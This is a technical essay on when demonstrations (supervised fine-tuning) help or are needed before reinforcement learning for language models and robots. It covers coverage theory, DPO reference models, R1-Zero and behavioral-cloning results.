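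"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" also tested whether any large set of instructions would work as well as demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on some 13,000 demonstrations. One explanation the paper offers is that such collections favor tasks that suit automatic scoring, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model trained mostly on short-answer tasks can learn to follow instructions but still rarely write the kind of response that customers want.

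Whether teaching a format counts as improving coverage depends on how responses are judged. A human labeler can recognize a good answer in an untidy layout, but a program that checks for the answer in a particular place will miss it anywhere else. Suppose a program assigns the rewards, and a model uses the required format in 2% of its responses and solves the problem in 20% of those. The model earns a reward on 0.4% of its attempts. If a few demonstrations raise its use of the format to 98%, it earns a reward on 19.6% of its attempts, even though it is no better at mathematics.

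### Keeping responses where the judgments apply

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, gives a different reason. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 123,000 Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries, minus a small validation set. These models did all three jobs of a reference model and also initialized the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues gave the KL penalty two purposes, as Rafailov and colleagues did later: preserving variety and keeping the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

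That last purpose requires a different kind of coverage, in which the comparisons cover what the policy writes. It doesn't require the reference model to write good summaries. If a base model had generated all the comparisons and also served as the reference model, the reward model would still have scored summaries like those it was trained on, though most of them would have been poor.

The demonstrations did not limit how good the summaries could become. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of this advantage came from longer summaries, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries in about 65% of comparisons when the researchers controlled for length.

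Rafailov and colleagues advise fitting the reference model to the preferred responses first when the pairs come from an unavailable model. This addresses a similar problem in DPO. In the invented example, suppose a public dataset contains only pairs of a B and a C, and the base model produces A 98.9% of the time. DPO can learn from these pairs to favor C over B and still leave A at 98.9%, because A appears in none of them. Fitting the preferred responses first moves the model's probability to the responses that the pairs compare.

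Rafailov and colleagues followed their own advice on 170,000 Anthropic dialogues, whose responses came from an unknown model. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on only the preferred responses, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference for DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tried that improved on the dataset's preferred responses. It did about as well as drawing 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not compare this with DPO from the unmodified Pythia, so it is unclear from this experiment how much the initial fine-tuning contributed.

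### Giving the penalty a model worth staying near

A better reference can give a better result for the same KL penalty, depending on the penalty's weight. For the invented example, the closed-form solution gives these average rewards, where the highest possible is 2:

| Penalty weight | Base model as reference | SFT model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.76 |

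Under the strong penalty, the base model is a poor anchor because the optimal policy still produces the mediocre A about 97% of the time. Under the weak penalty, the base model is the better anchor because it gives C ten times the probability that the SFT model does, though this advantage is only theoretical if training never samples C. This reason is therefore also about coverage, but it concerns how strongly the penalty discourages a response rather than whether training samples it.

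### Starting from a prompted model

Some developers have replaced demonstrations with a prompt. Anthropic did this for the assistant that preceded Constitutional AI, using a method called context distillation. As *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains, the researchers placed a prompt designed to draw out helpful, honest and harmless behavior in front of a large amount of text. Half of the text came from the pretraining data and half from StackExchange question-and-answer pages, formatted as conversations between a human and an assistant. The researchers recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens with the prompt in place, then trained the model to give similar probabilities without it. They used the resulting model as the starting point for reinforcement learning from human preferences.

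Humans wrote the StackExchange answers, but the model was trained to match its own predictions with the prompt in place. Context distillation therefore teaches the model to do without a prompt what it can already do with one, and whatever the prompted model rarely does stays rare. It is a sensible substitute for demonstrations when a prompt is enough to make a base model act as an assistant. In the InstructGPT evaluations, prompted GPT-3 fell between plain GPT-3 and the SFT model, which suggests that a prompt then achieved only part of what demonstrations did.

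### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The best-known model trained without the demonstration stage is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding correct answers and the use of a required format for the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

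For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the same base model on thousands of long worked solutions, which it called "cold-start" data. R1 produced readable reasoning and reached about 80% on the same competition. Comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the cold-start data, because R1 also went through a second round of both SFT and reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero's writing was untidy because its reward checked only the answer and the required format, not because the model failed to find responses that earned a reward. A correct solution that mixed two languages scored the same as one in clear English or Chinese. The cold-start data added the preference for clear writing that the reward left out. DeepSeek later added a reward for consistent language, which addresses part of the problem without demonstrations.

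Bansal, Mohri and colleagues reported a more controlled experiment in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (June 2026). They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. From each copy, they ran reinforcement learning directly, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, all on mathematics problems with checked answers. The KL penalty was very weak, so the quality of the reference model mattered little, and the comparison mainly tested whether the model could find correct solutions by itself.

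On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, direct reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, it did as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, without using any written solutions. It also beat SFT alone on the first attempt.

The early successes were unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs that differed only in their random seed failed to improve, and the 18% figure comes from a run that succeeded. In one failed run, the reward on held-out problems stalled at 10%, the amount given for correct formatting alone. The reward on the training problems was nearly the same as in a successful run, so it didn't reveal the failure. The model had learned the format that demonstrations would have taught it, but not the mathematics needed to solve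 the held-out problems.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct training still helped, but throughout pretraining it stayed behind SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with four times as many parameters started with better scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the small model's pretraining worked much better. Direct training then matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

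This is weak evidence against demonstrations, because the pretraining data contained a lot of similar text and so supplied part of what SFT would have. Mathematics made up 20% of the original mix, which also included FLAN, the instruction collection that Ouyang and colleagues had tested. The additional text included almost 900 million tokens of conversational solutions to problems in the style of MATH.

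The number of demonstrations per problem also affected the results. The main comparison used one written solution per problem, but the dataset has about 23 on average. When the researchers trained on all of them, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning at finding at least one correct answer in 8 or 32 attempts. SFT on all the solutions followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results on the first attempt. A varied set of demonstrations therefore helped the model reach solutions that it did not find through its own sampling.

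Bansal and colleagues also report that direct reinforcement learning increased the chance of success in 32 attempts, while reinforcement learning after SFT slightly reduced it. They describe the first pattern as expanding the model's distribution and the second as sharpening it. Both terms describe the change from each run's starting point, and SFT had already raised the 32-attempt score substantially before reinforcement learning began. On GSM8K, the two routes finished at about the same level. SFT also lowered scores on benchmarks outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

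### Where direct training broke down

Tool-using agents are a harder test because they may need to take actions the base model hasn't learned. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on four tasks with automatically checked rewards. For mathematics and instruction following, they applied reinforcement learning directly because they judged that the model already had the basic skills. For web-style search over Wikipedia and for online customer service, they first fine-tuned the model on successful attempts.

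| Task and benchmark | Training | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2026) | reinforcement learning only | 6.5 | 25.8 |
| Instruction following (IF-Eval) | reinforcement learning only | 46.0 | 86.2 |
| Search (Natural Questions) | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 49.9 |
| Customer service (τ³-Bench retail) | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 3.5 | 33.2 |

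The researchers chose the training for each task in advance, so the table doesn't show that search needed SFT. They tested the need for SFT separately by running reinforcement learning on search without it. The share of correctly formatted responses fell, and more and more responses hit the length limit. To search, the model has to write the tool's name and arguments as structured data between special markers. A mistake there can do more harm than a badly formatted mathematics answer, because without a valid query the model gets no search results to reason about.

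The evidence is good but limited, because Wang and colleagues show these failures in the training curves but do not give a final search score for the model trained without SFT. Coverage alone does not easily explain the fall in valid formatting, since the base model must have produced some valid responses at the start, and training made them rarer. Perhaps those early responses seldom led to a correct answer, so training did little to reinforce the format. Examples in the prompt or a larger reward for valid calls might have helped, though demonstrations are an easy way to teach a fixed format.

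Their results also show that direct reinforcement learning can itself weaken some abilities. The model trained only on instruction following fell from 6.5% to zero on AIME, even as its score on MMLU-Redux, a broad knowledge test, rose from 65% to 80%. Bansal and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning does not harm other abilities may not hold outside their mathematics runs.

### What developers do in 2026

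Developers of several recent models used more than one round of demonstrations and reinforcement learning, often taking the demonstrations from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 by training specialist models, collecting their responses, filtering out the bad ones and fine-tuning a single model on the rest. A light round of reinforcement learning followed, mostly to improve safety and style and to reduce unnecessary refusals. The specialists had learned many of the good responses through reinforcement learning, and SFT then made those responses common in the final model.

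Other developers use on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) writes a response and a stronger teacher model provides a target for each token. DeepSeek-V4 uses several teachers to combine the skills of specialist models, and Z.ai's GLM-5 uses the method as a final step to recover abilities that earlier stages had weakened. Because the student gets feedback on every token, it can learn before it happens to produce a complete correct response. But the method usually trains only on what the student writes, so it gives no feedback on good approaches that the teacher would take but the student rarely tries.

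When Wang and colleagues used this method with the usual loss to restore search skills that a model had lost during customer-service training, its responses became longer until all of them hit the length limit, and none were valid. Training was stable once they added a second term that pushed the student toward the teacher's likely tokens wherever the teacher was uncertain. Like SFT, this term raises the probability of tokens the student seldom writes.

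### When a developer can skip the stage

A simple check is to sample the base model on the training problems and see how often it succeeds. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterward. Arithmetic helps explain why their run from a 2% starting point succeeded. They drew 32 responses per problem, so if every problem had a 2% success rate, about 48% of problems would yield at least one correct response, compared with about 0.3% at a success rate of 0.01%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the share with at least one correct response is lower for the same average success rate.

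A check of a checkpoint's success rate has to match the conditions of training. Bansal and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt when they measured their base checkpoints, because the checkpoints could not reliably follow instructions without them. A developer who then trains without those examples may start from a much lower success rate. Drawing more responses per problem does not always help either. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues trained a finished 1-billion-parameter model on problems that it had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Five draws per problem led to about the same final accuracy as 64, with much less computation.

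A high success rate is not enough if the reward leaves out something the developer cares about, as with R1-Zero's mixed languages, or if a strong KL penalty keeps the model near a poor reference. The case for skipping SFT is therefore strongest for mathematics and similar tasks, where a program can check the answer, the format is easy to learn, and pretraining has already supplied many worked solutions. There is much less evidence for skipping it in open-ended assistants trained on human preferences. Anthropic's 2022 model is the closest example, and its developers still used a prompt and a round of distillation to make it behave like an assistant before they asked people to compare its answers.

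## How fitting demonstrations raises the probability of target responses

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model that best fits the demonstrations badly underweights only a small share of the demonstrators' responses, and that this share shrinks as the dataset grows. In this sense, minimizing the SFT loss prepares a model for preference optimization or reinforcement learning, even though the loss includes nothing about sampling or rewards. They had pretraining in mind, but their theory treats the data as prompts paired with responses, which they note is closer to SFT.

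### What the demonstrations must contain

Write $\pi_D$ for the distribution of responses that the demonstrators produce, $\pi_T$ for a better target and $\hat\pi$ for the fitted model. Chen and colleagues prove a chain rule for the coverage profile, which holds for any $M \ge 2$ and $N \ge 2$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_T\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;\le\; M\cdot \mathrm{Cov}_{N/M}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;+\; \mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_D)$$

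Better fitting reduces $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/M}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, the share of the demonstrators' responses to which the model assigns too little probability. The multiplier $M$ accounts for demonstrators who are often wrong.

Better fitting does not change $\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_D)$, the share of the target's responses that the demonstrators rarely or never write. In the invented example, the target produces C 20% of the time and the demonstrators never do, so the bound cannot fall below 20% however many demonstrations there are. The model may still give C a useful probability, but only because of pretraining.

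The theory therefore assumes that the demonstrators produce good responses reasonably often. *TailSFT* (2026), which proposes filtering SFT examples, makes the same assumption about its data.

### Why the log loss favors coverage

Suppose the demonstrators give some response with probability 1%, and a model gives it with probability only 0.001%. Each time the response appears in the data, the model's log loss is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ higher than that of the demonstrators' own distribution, even though the two probabilities differ by less than one percentage point.

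The model can offset a little of this loss by giving the other responses more probability. It has only about 1% of probability to redistribute, which raises the others by about 1% in relative terms and reduces the loss by about 0.01 on each demonstration where one of them appears. In 1,000 demonstrations, the rare response should appear about 10 times, so underweighting it adds 69 to the total loss on those demonstrations and subtracts about 10 on the rest. The underweighting model fits better only if the rare response appears once or not at all, which has a probability of about 0.05%.

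The general proof follows the same pattern. If a model underweights a share $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrators' responses by a factor of at least $N$, about $\varepsilon n$ of the $n$ demonstrations each lower its log-likelihood relative to $\pi_D$ by at least $\log N$. To fit the data as well as $\pi_D$, the model must make up that loss on the other demonstrations, but models in the class can outperform the true distribution by chance only to a limited extent. Since the best-fitting model does at least as well as $\pi_D$, its $\varepsilon$ must be small.

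### Why KL divergence gives too pessimistic an answer

There is an easier argument, but it gives a much weaker result. Minimizing the SFT loss also minimizes the KL divergence from $\pi_D$ to the model, if there is enough data, and a small divergence implies good coverage:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log N - 1} \qquad (N > e)$$

With a divergence of 2 and a budget of 1,000 draws, this guarantees only that the model badly underweights at most 34% of responses. Lowering that bound to 10% would take about 1.3 billion draws. The formula is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so a better proof of the same statement would not help.

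Longer responses increase the divergence, because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. Chen and colleagues construct a class of models with a single parameter. For any method of picking a model from this class, some data distribution makes the divergence at least $H/(4n)$ with probability at least 25%, where $H$ is the response length in tokens.

Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose demonstrators choose between two responses and give the rare one with probability $p$ (a Bernoulli distribution). The best-fitting model copies the observed frequency. With $p = 1\%$ and 50 demonstrations, the rare response is missing from the data about 61% of the time. The fitted model then gives it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence contains the term $p \log(p/0)$, which is infinite. A finite dataset of any size has some chance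 of missing the rare response, so the expected divergence is infinite too.

The coverage profile, however, is only 1%, because the model misses a response that makes up 1% of what the demonstrators write. With 2,000 demonstrations, the rare response's observed frequency is more than half its true frequency about 99% of the time, and the model then underweights neither response by a factor of two. In general, a response with probability $p$ is absent from $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a common response is very unlikely to be missing, and a missing rare response adds little to the coverage profile. Averaged over datasets, a response adds $p(1-p)^n$, which is at most about $0.37/n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the coverage error is at most on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/n$.

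Chen and colleagues found the same contrast for longer responses when they trained small transformers to write paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path worked. In another 5%, half of the layers offered two usable nodes, and the demonstrator chose between them by a rule that the models could not learn from the available data. A model that guesses at these choices adds $0.05 \times (H/2) \times \ln 2$ to the overall divergence, where $H$ is now the number of layers. That is 0.14 for 8 layers and 0.42 for 24, although graphs with such choices make up 5% of the data in both cases. In the experiment, the final divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile did not depend on it.

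### The general theorem

Theorem 4.1 in *The Coverage Principle* extends this result from two responses to general classes of models. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can choose from, and assume realizability, which means that $\Pi$ contains $\pi_D$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the model in $\Pi$ that gives the $n$ demonstrations the highest likelihood. For any $N \ge 8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

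$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi,\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}}_{\text{fine term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi,\,c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}_{\text{coarse term}}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor, and $c$ is another fixed constant. The covering number $\mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi,\alpha)$ measures how varied the class $\Pi$ is. It is the smallest number of representative models such that every model in $\Pi$ has a representative whose log-probabilities are within $\alpha$ of its own for every response.

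The fine term reflects the difficulty of telling very similar models apart. It shrinks slowly as the sampling budget $N$ grows, because going from 1,000 draws to a million only doubles $\log N$. The coarse term covers the failure in the coin example, where a response is absent from the data. It treats two models as equivalent if their probabilities never differ by more than a factor of $N^c$, so it distinguishes fewer models at larger budgets. Chen and colleagues show that neither term can be removed in general.

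Neither term explicitly includes response length, though a class of models may become more varied as responses get longer. Foster and colleagues also use linear softmax models with $d$ features per token, for which the bound is roughly $d/n$ times factors that include the logarithm of the length. Taken literally, this bound guarantees nothing for a model with billions of parameters and a few thousand demonstrations.

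Another theorem covers linear models with any number of features, as long as the features have bounded size $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\star^2}{n\log N}} + \frac{B^2}{n}$$

$\sigma_\star^2$ is the sum, over the tokens of a response, of how much the next token's features vary given the earlier tokens. A predictable token adds almost nothing, so a 1,000-token solution with only twenty hard-to-predict tokens may behave more like a 20-token sequence. If most tokens are hard to predict, however, $\sigma_\star^2$ grows with length, and so does the number of demonstrations needed. The theorem assumes fixed features, but fine-tuning a language model usually changes them.

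### When no model fits the data exactly

Real demonstrations come from people or other models, and we have no reason to expect the model class being trained to contain their distribution exactly. If it doesn't, realizability fails, and a lower loss can mean worse coverage.

This happened in the graph experiment where coverage deteriorated during training. The fine-tuning data were 90% one type of graph and 10% another. The demonstrator followed opposite rules for the two types, and the feature that distinguished them was too hard for the model to learn. A model that can't tell the types apart gets the lowest loss by following the majority rule 90% of the time, which underweights every minority path tenfold. Following each rule half the time gives a higher loss but underweights each path only twofold. Coverage was best partway through training, when the model handled both types about equally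 well, and further training then made coverage of the minority type worse.

More demonstrations don't necessarily solve this problem. In another construction by Chen and colleagues, the model class contains a model that is close to the truth for every response, but maximum likelihood chooses one with worse coverage at least a quarter of the time, regardless of dataset size. They propose choosing between checkpoints with a tournament instead of by loss. It compares each checkpoint with every other checkpoint, counts the held-out responses to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability, and picks the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, the tournament selected checkpoints with better pass@N than KL divergence did.

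### What plain gradient descent achieves

The theorem concerns the model with the highest likelihood, which training may not find. For linear softmax models, Chen and colleagues also analyze one pass of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each demonstration by a fixed learning rate times the gradient. The result is weaker. In some problems, whatever the fixed rate, the coverage error after $T$ demonstrations is at least on the order of

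$$\min\left\{\frac{H}{T\log N},\;1\right\}$$

even when $\sigma_\star^2$ is at most 1. Doubling the response length can therefore double the number of demonstrations needed, even if the additional tokens are easy to predict.

One learning rate has to suit every prompt. The gradient grows with the number of tokens for some prompts, so a large rate makes training unstable, but a rate low enough to keep training stable makes progress very slow on prompts with small gradients. Normalizing the gradient (dividing it by roughly its own size) removes the dependence on length. Chen and colleagues prove this for updates that average over several demonstrations. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, get a similar improvement from an adaptive learning rate without averaging, but they assume that every prompt has a single correct response that the model's features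 separate clearly from the others.

This weakness may matter less in practice than the theorem suggests. Most developers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each part of the gradient, and Chen and colleagues speculate that it has a similar benefit. They used Adam in the graph experiments.

### When a clone cannot be improved

In all these results, the model may still miss a small share of what the demonstrators do. In robotics, where demonstrations are expensive and datasets can be tiny, that share may contain the one action needed for reinforcement learning. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*. Robotics researchers call fitting demonstrations behavior cloning, and their models choose an action in each state instead of a response to each prompt.

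In the simplest version, with a short list of states and actions, the clone copies how often the demonstrators took each action in each state. If they took an action in 3 of 10 visits to a state, the clone takes it there 30% of the time, and it never takes an action they never took in that state. Without reward information, no method can guarantee performance much closer to the demonstrators' than this clone's.

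Wagenmaker and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows how such a clone can be impossible to improve with further training. The example has one state and three actions. The demonstrators choose action 1 with probability $1-4\varepsilon$ and actions 2 and 3 with probability $2\varepsilon$ each. Either action 2 or action 3 always earns a reward of 1, and the other two actions earn nothing.

If $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the demonstrators choose action 1 in 96% of demonstrations, and a dataset of 16 demonstrations contains neither action 2 nor action 3 about 52% of the time. The clone then always chooses action 1 and earns nothing. Even a million attempts by the clone would not show which of the other two actions is good, so any rule for picking the final policy has an expected reward at least 0.5 below the optimum in one of the two cases.

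The clone imitates the demonstrators almost perfectly if judged by average reward, since its average is 0 and theirs is 0.02. But it no longer takes the action that would have earned a reward of 1.

### Random actions and add-one smoothing

One remedy is to make the clone take a random action some small fraction $\alpha$ of the time. This gives every action a positive probability, but it also adds errors where the clone would otherwise choose correctly. Suppose a task requires the right choice between two actions at each of 100 steps. With $\alpha = 1\%$, a clone that would otherwise make no errors chooses wrongly 0.5% of the time and fails the task about 39% of the time.

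To compare remedies, Wagenmaker and colleagues say that a policy $\pi$ achieves demonstrator action coverage with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every action $a$ in every state $s$ and at every step,

$$\pi(a\mid s) \;\ge\; \gamma\,\pi_{\mathrm{dem}}(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{dem}}$ is the demonstrators' policy. A policy with $\gamma = 0.01$ may need 100 times as many attempts as the demonstrators to produce one of their actions.

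Random noise provably has to become weaker as the dataset grows if the noisy policy is held to the same standard as the clone, because more demonstrations make the clone better. The clone's expected shortfall from the demonstrators is at most on the order of $H^2 S\log T/T$, for $T$ demonstrated trajectories of $H$ steps in an environment with $S$ states. For the noisy policy to meet the same bound in some problems, $\alpha$ can't be much larger than the bound, and $\gamma$ can't be much larger than the bound divided by the number of actions $A$. Finding a missing action can then take a number of attempts that grows almost in proportion to $T$.

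Posterior behavioral cloning (PostBC) instead adds variety where the data are thin. It starts from a uniform prior over the demonstrators' possible policies and averages over the policies that remain plausible given the demonstrations. For a state that appears in the data, this gives

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{post}}(a\mid s) = \frac{\text{count}(s,a)+1}{\text{total}(s)+A}$$

Statisticians call this add-one smoothing because it counts every action one more time than the demonstrators took it. In a state that never appears in the demonstrations, all actions are equally likely. PostBC then mixes this estimate with the ordinary behavior-cloned policy.

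Suppose a robot has four possible actions. The demonstrations contain 2 visits to one state and 200 visits to another, and the demonstrators took the same action every time.

| Policy | Each unseen action, after 2 visits | Each unseen action, after 200 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 0% | 0% |
| Clone with 5% random actions | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Add-one estimate | 16.7% | 0.49% |
| 90% clone, 10% add-one estimate | 1.67% | 0.05% |

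The mixture explores the unfamiliar state slightly more than the noisy clone does, but in the familiar state it departs from the demonstrated action only 0.15% of the time, compared with 3.75% for the noisy clone. Exploring the unfamiliar state reduces performance little, because the ordinary clone may well be wrong there too. Two visits are too few to establish that the demonstrators would always take the same action.

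Theorem 1 makes this precise for a slightly modified estimate, which adds more than one to each count when the dataset is large compared with the number of actions. If the add-one part has a weight of about $1/\max\{A, H, \log(HT)\}$, the mixture has the same performance guarantee as the clone, up to a constant. If the demonstrators take an action less than about $1/A$ of the time, the mixture gives it at least a fraction $1/(A+H)$ of its probability under their policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. For more common actions, the guaranteed fraction can be as low as $1/\big(A(A+H)\big)$. Unlike the guarantee for random noise, these fractions barely depend on the number of demonstrations.

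According to Theorem 2, no method can do much better while matching the clone's performance guarantee. In a family of problems with one state and one step, $\gamma$ can be at most on the order of $\log T/A$. PostBC is therefore close to optimal when tasks have no more steps than actions, but the theorem does not establish this for long tasks with few actions.

### What happened on robots

Real robots' actions are continuous, so there are no counts to smooth. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained several predictors on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measured how much the predictors disagreed in each state. They then added random noise to the demonstrated actions, with more noise where the predictors disagreed more, and trained the robot's policy on the result with the usual supervised loss. For comparison, they trained other policies on actions with the same amount of noise in every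 state.

They tested three single-task settings from the Robomimic simulator and 16 kitchen tasks from the Libero simulator, using only whether the robot succeeded as the reward. In one set of tests, each policy made 1,000 attempts at a task, and the researchers trained a model on these attempts to estimate the value of each action. The policy then sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the highest estimated value. The success rates, in percent, were:

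| Task | Ordinary clone | Same noise everywhere | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 59.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Can | 70.3 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Square | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 33.1 | 43.1 | 55.1 |

On Can, uniform noise did slightly better than PostBC, although the difference is within the statistical uncertainty. With 2,000 attempts, PostBC was slightly ahead on Can, and all three methods were within three points of each other on Square. PostBC's lead on Libero grew, with a success rate of 63.4% against 47.6% for uniform noise and 36.3% for the clone. Before this additional training, the PostBC policies succeeded about as often as the ordinary clones, so the wider range of actions had not made them noticeably worse.

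PostBC's advantage depends on having few demonstrations. After fine-tuning on Square with DSRL, a reinforcement learning method, PostBC policies did about equally well at every dataset size, while the other methods did much worse with smaller datasets. With 50 demonstrations, ordinary cloning and uniform noise did as well as PostBC. This agrees with the theory, since more data leaves less uncertainty, which makes PostBC almost the same as ordinary cloning.

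The researchers also trained a real robot arm on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone succeeded in 5 of 20 trials and PostBC in 13. On a different task, picking up a banana, the clone succeeded in 10 of 20 and PostBC in 16. The differences are large, but the samples are small, and the researchers tuned some settings separately for each method and reported the best results.

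One experiment complicates the explanation. A policy with a wider range of actions might help because it collects better data during practice, or because it offers better options to choose from afterward. On Lift, with 2,000 attempts, the researchers used different policies for the two roles:

| Policy during practice | Policy when tested | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Clone | 68.1 |
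| Clone | PostBC | 82.7 |
| PostBC | Clone | 29.4 |
| PostBC | PostBC | 81.3 |

The clone's practice attempts provided enough information to judge actions, but the clone rarely proposed the best ones. The improvement came from having PostBC's actions available at test time, so on this task the clone was not stuck in the way Proposition 2 describes.

### How the two theories fit together

Wagenmaker and colleagues describe their work as complementary to Chen and colleagues', and the three-action problem shows why both can be right. After training on 16 demonstrations that contain only action 1, the clone misses 4% of the demonstrators' behavior, which is well within what maximum likelihood theory allows for so few examples.

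Changing the target can remove the guarantee. If action 2 is the good one, the target always takes it, while the demonstrators take it 2% of the time, so the chain rule multiplies the 4% by 50. The result is 200%, which guarantees nothing. It would take about 150 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing action 2 even once. Maximum likelihood therefore gives good coverage of what demonstrators usually do, but covers their rare successes only when there is enough data to include them. Gradient normalization would not help, because the clone already fits the data perfectly.

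The two theories also measure coverage differently. The coverage profile does not count a missed behavior as a failure if the demonstrators rarely do it, while Wagenmaker and colleagues' demonstrator action coverage fails if a policy leaves out a single action in a single state. But their condition applies to one step at a time, so a policy can meet it with $\gamma = 0.5$ and still be far less likely than the demonstrators to produce a long sequence of right actions.

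### What a pretrained language model changes

Unlike the counting model, which starts with an empty table, a language model gives every response some probability before it sees any demonstrations, because its softmax never outputs exactly zero. Training on one proof can also make similar proofs more likely, because responses share parameters. A language model may therefore need far fewer examples than the counting model suggests.

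Add-one smoothing itself would be useless for language. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token that followed the same text in all of 100 demonstrations would get a probability of only $101/100{,}100$, or about 0.1%. The uniform prior treats every token as equally plausible, while pretraining provides a much better guess. A prior centered on the base model, with the weight of $m$ imaginary demonstrations, would instead give

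$$\frac{\text{count}(x,y)+m\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}{\text{total}(x)+m}$$

With 20 demonstrations of B and $m = 10$, the probabilities in the invented example become 33% for A, 67% for B and 0.033% for C. A and B are close to their values in the example's SFT model, but C keeps about three times as much probability as it does there, because A and C shrink in the same proportion, which ordinary fine-tuning does not enforce. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their method would improve the fine-tuning of language models.

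Theory also suggests that some responses remain out of reach for a pretrained model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study reinforcement learning that checks only whether the whole response is correct. If the base model gives the correct response a reasonable probability, the number of checks needed is roughly inversely proportional to that probability. If the base model does little better than random guessing, the number may grow exponentially with response length.

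Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly tested how much a response's starting probability matters. They rewarded models when a program detected the exact words of a film quotation about a box of chocolates. Before this reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned some models on film lines, 20% of which were this quotation, and trained others to avoid it. The models fine-tuned on the quotation quickly learned to produce it. The models trained to avoid it never did, and neither did an unmodified Qwen3-8B base model.

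Unmodified models that sometimes produced the quotation gave mixed results. Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5%, showed no visible progress for 40 steps, and then learned. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. These models also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison does not establish a threshold. The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the probability deliberately. However, training on the exact answer is a much easier test than training on ordinary demonstrations.

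Clay and colleagues also found that a reward for partial progress could teach a behavior whose initial probability was negligible. For the quotation, they scored each response by how many edits it would take to turn it into the target. A developer needs the exact target to compute that score, and could also use it as a demonstration.

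## How much later feedback demonstrations can save

A model that already produces good responses should need less trial and error afterward. In *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) calculate how much less for the usual order of training, where a model first clones an expert from demonstrations and then maximizes reward under a KL penalty toward the clone. With $N$ demonstrations, the number of further attempts needed to bring the final policy's average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible falls from the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ to the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2 N)$.

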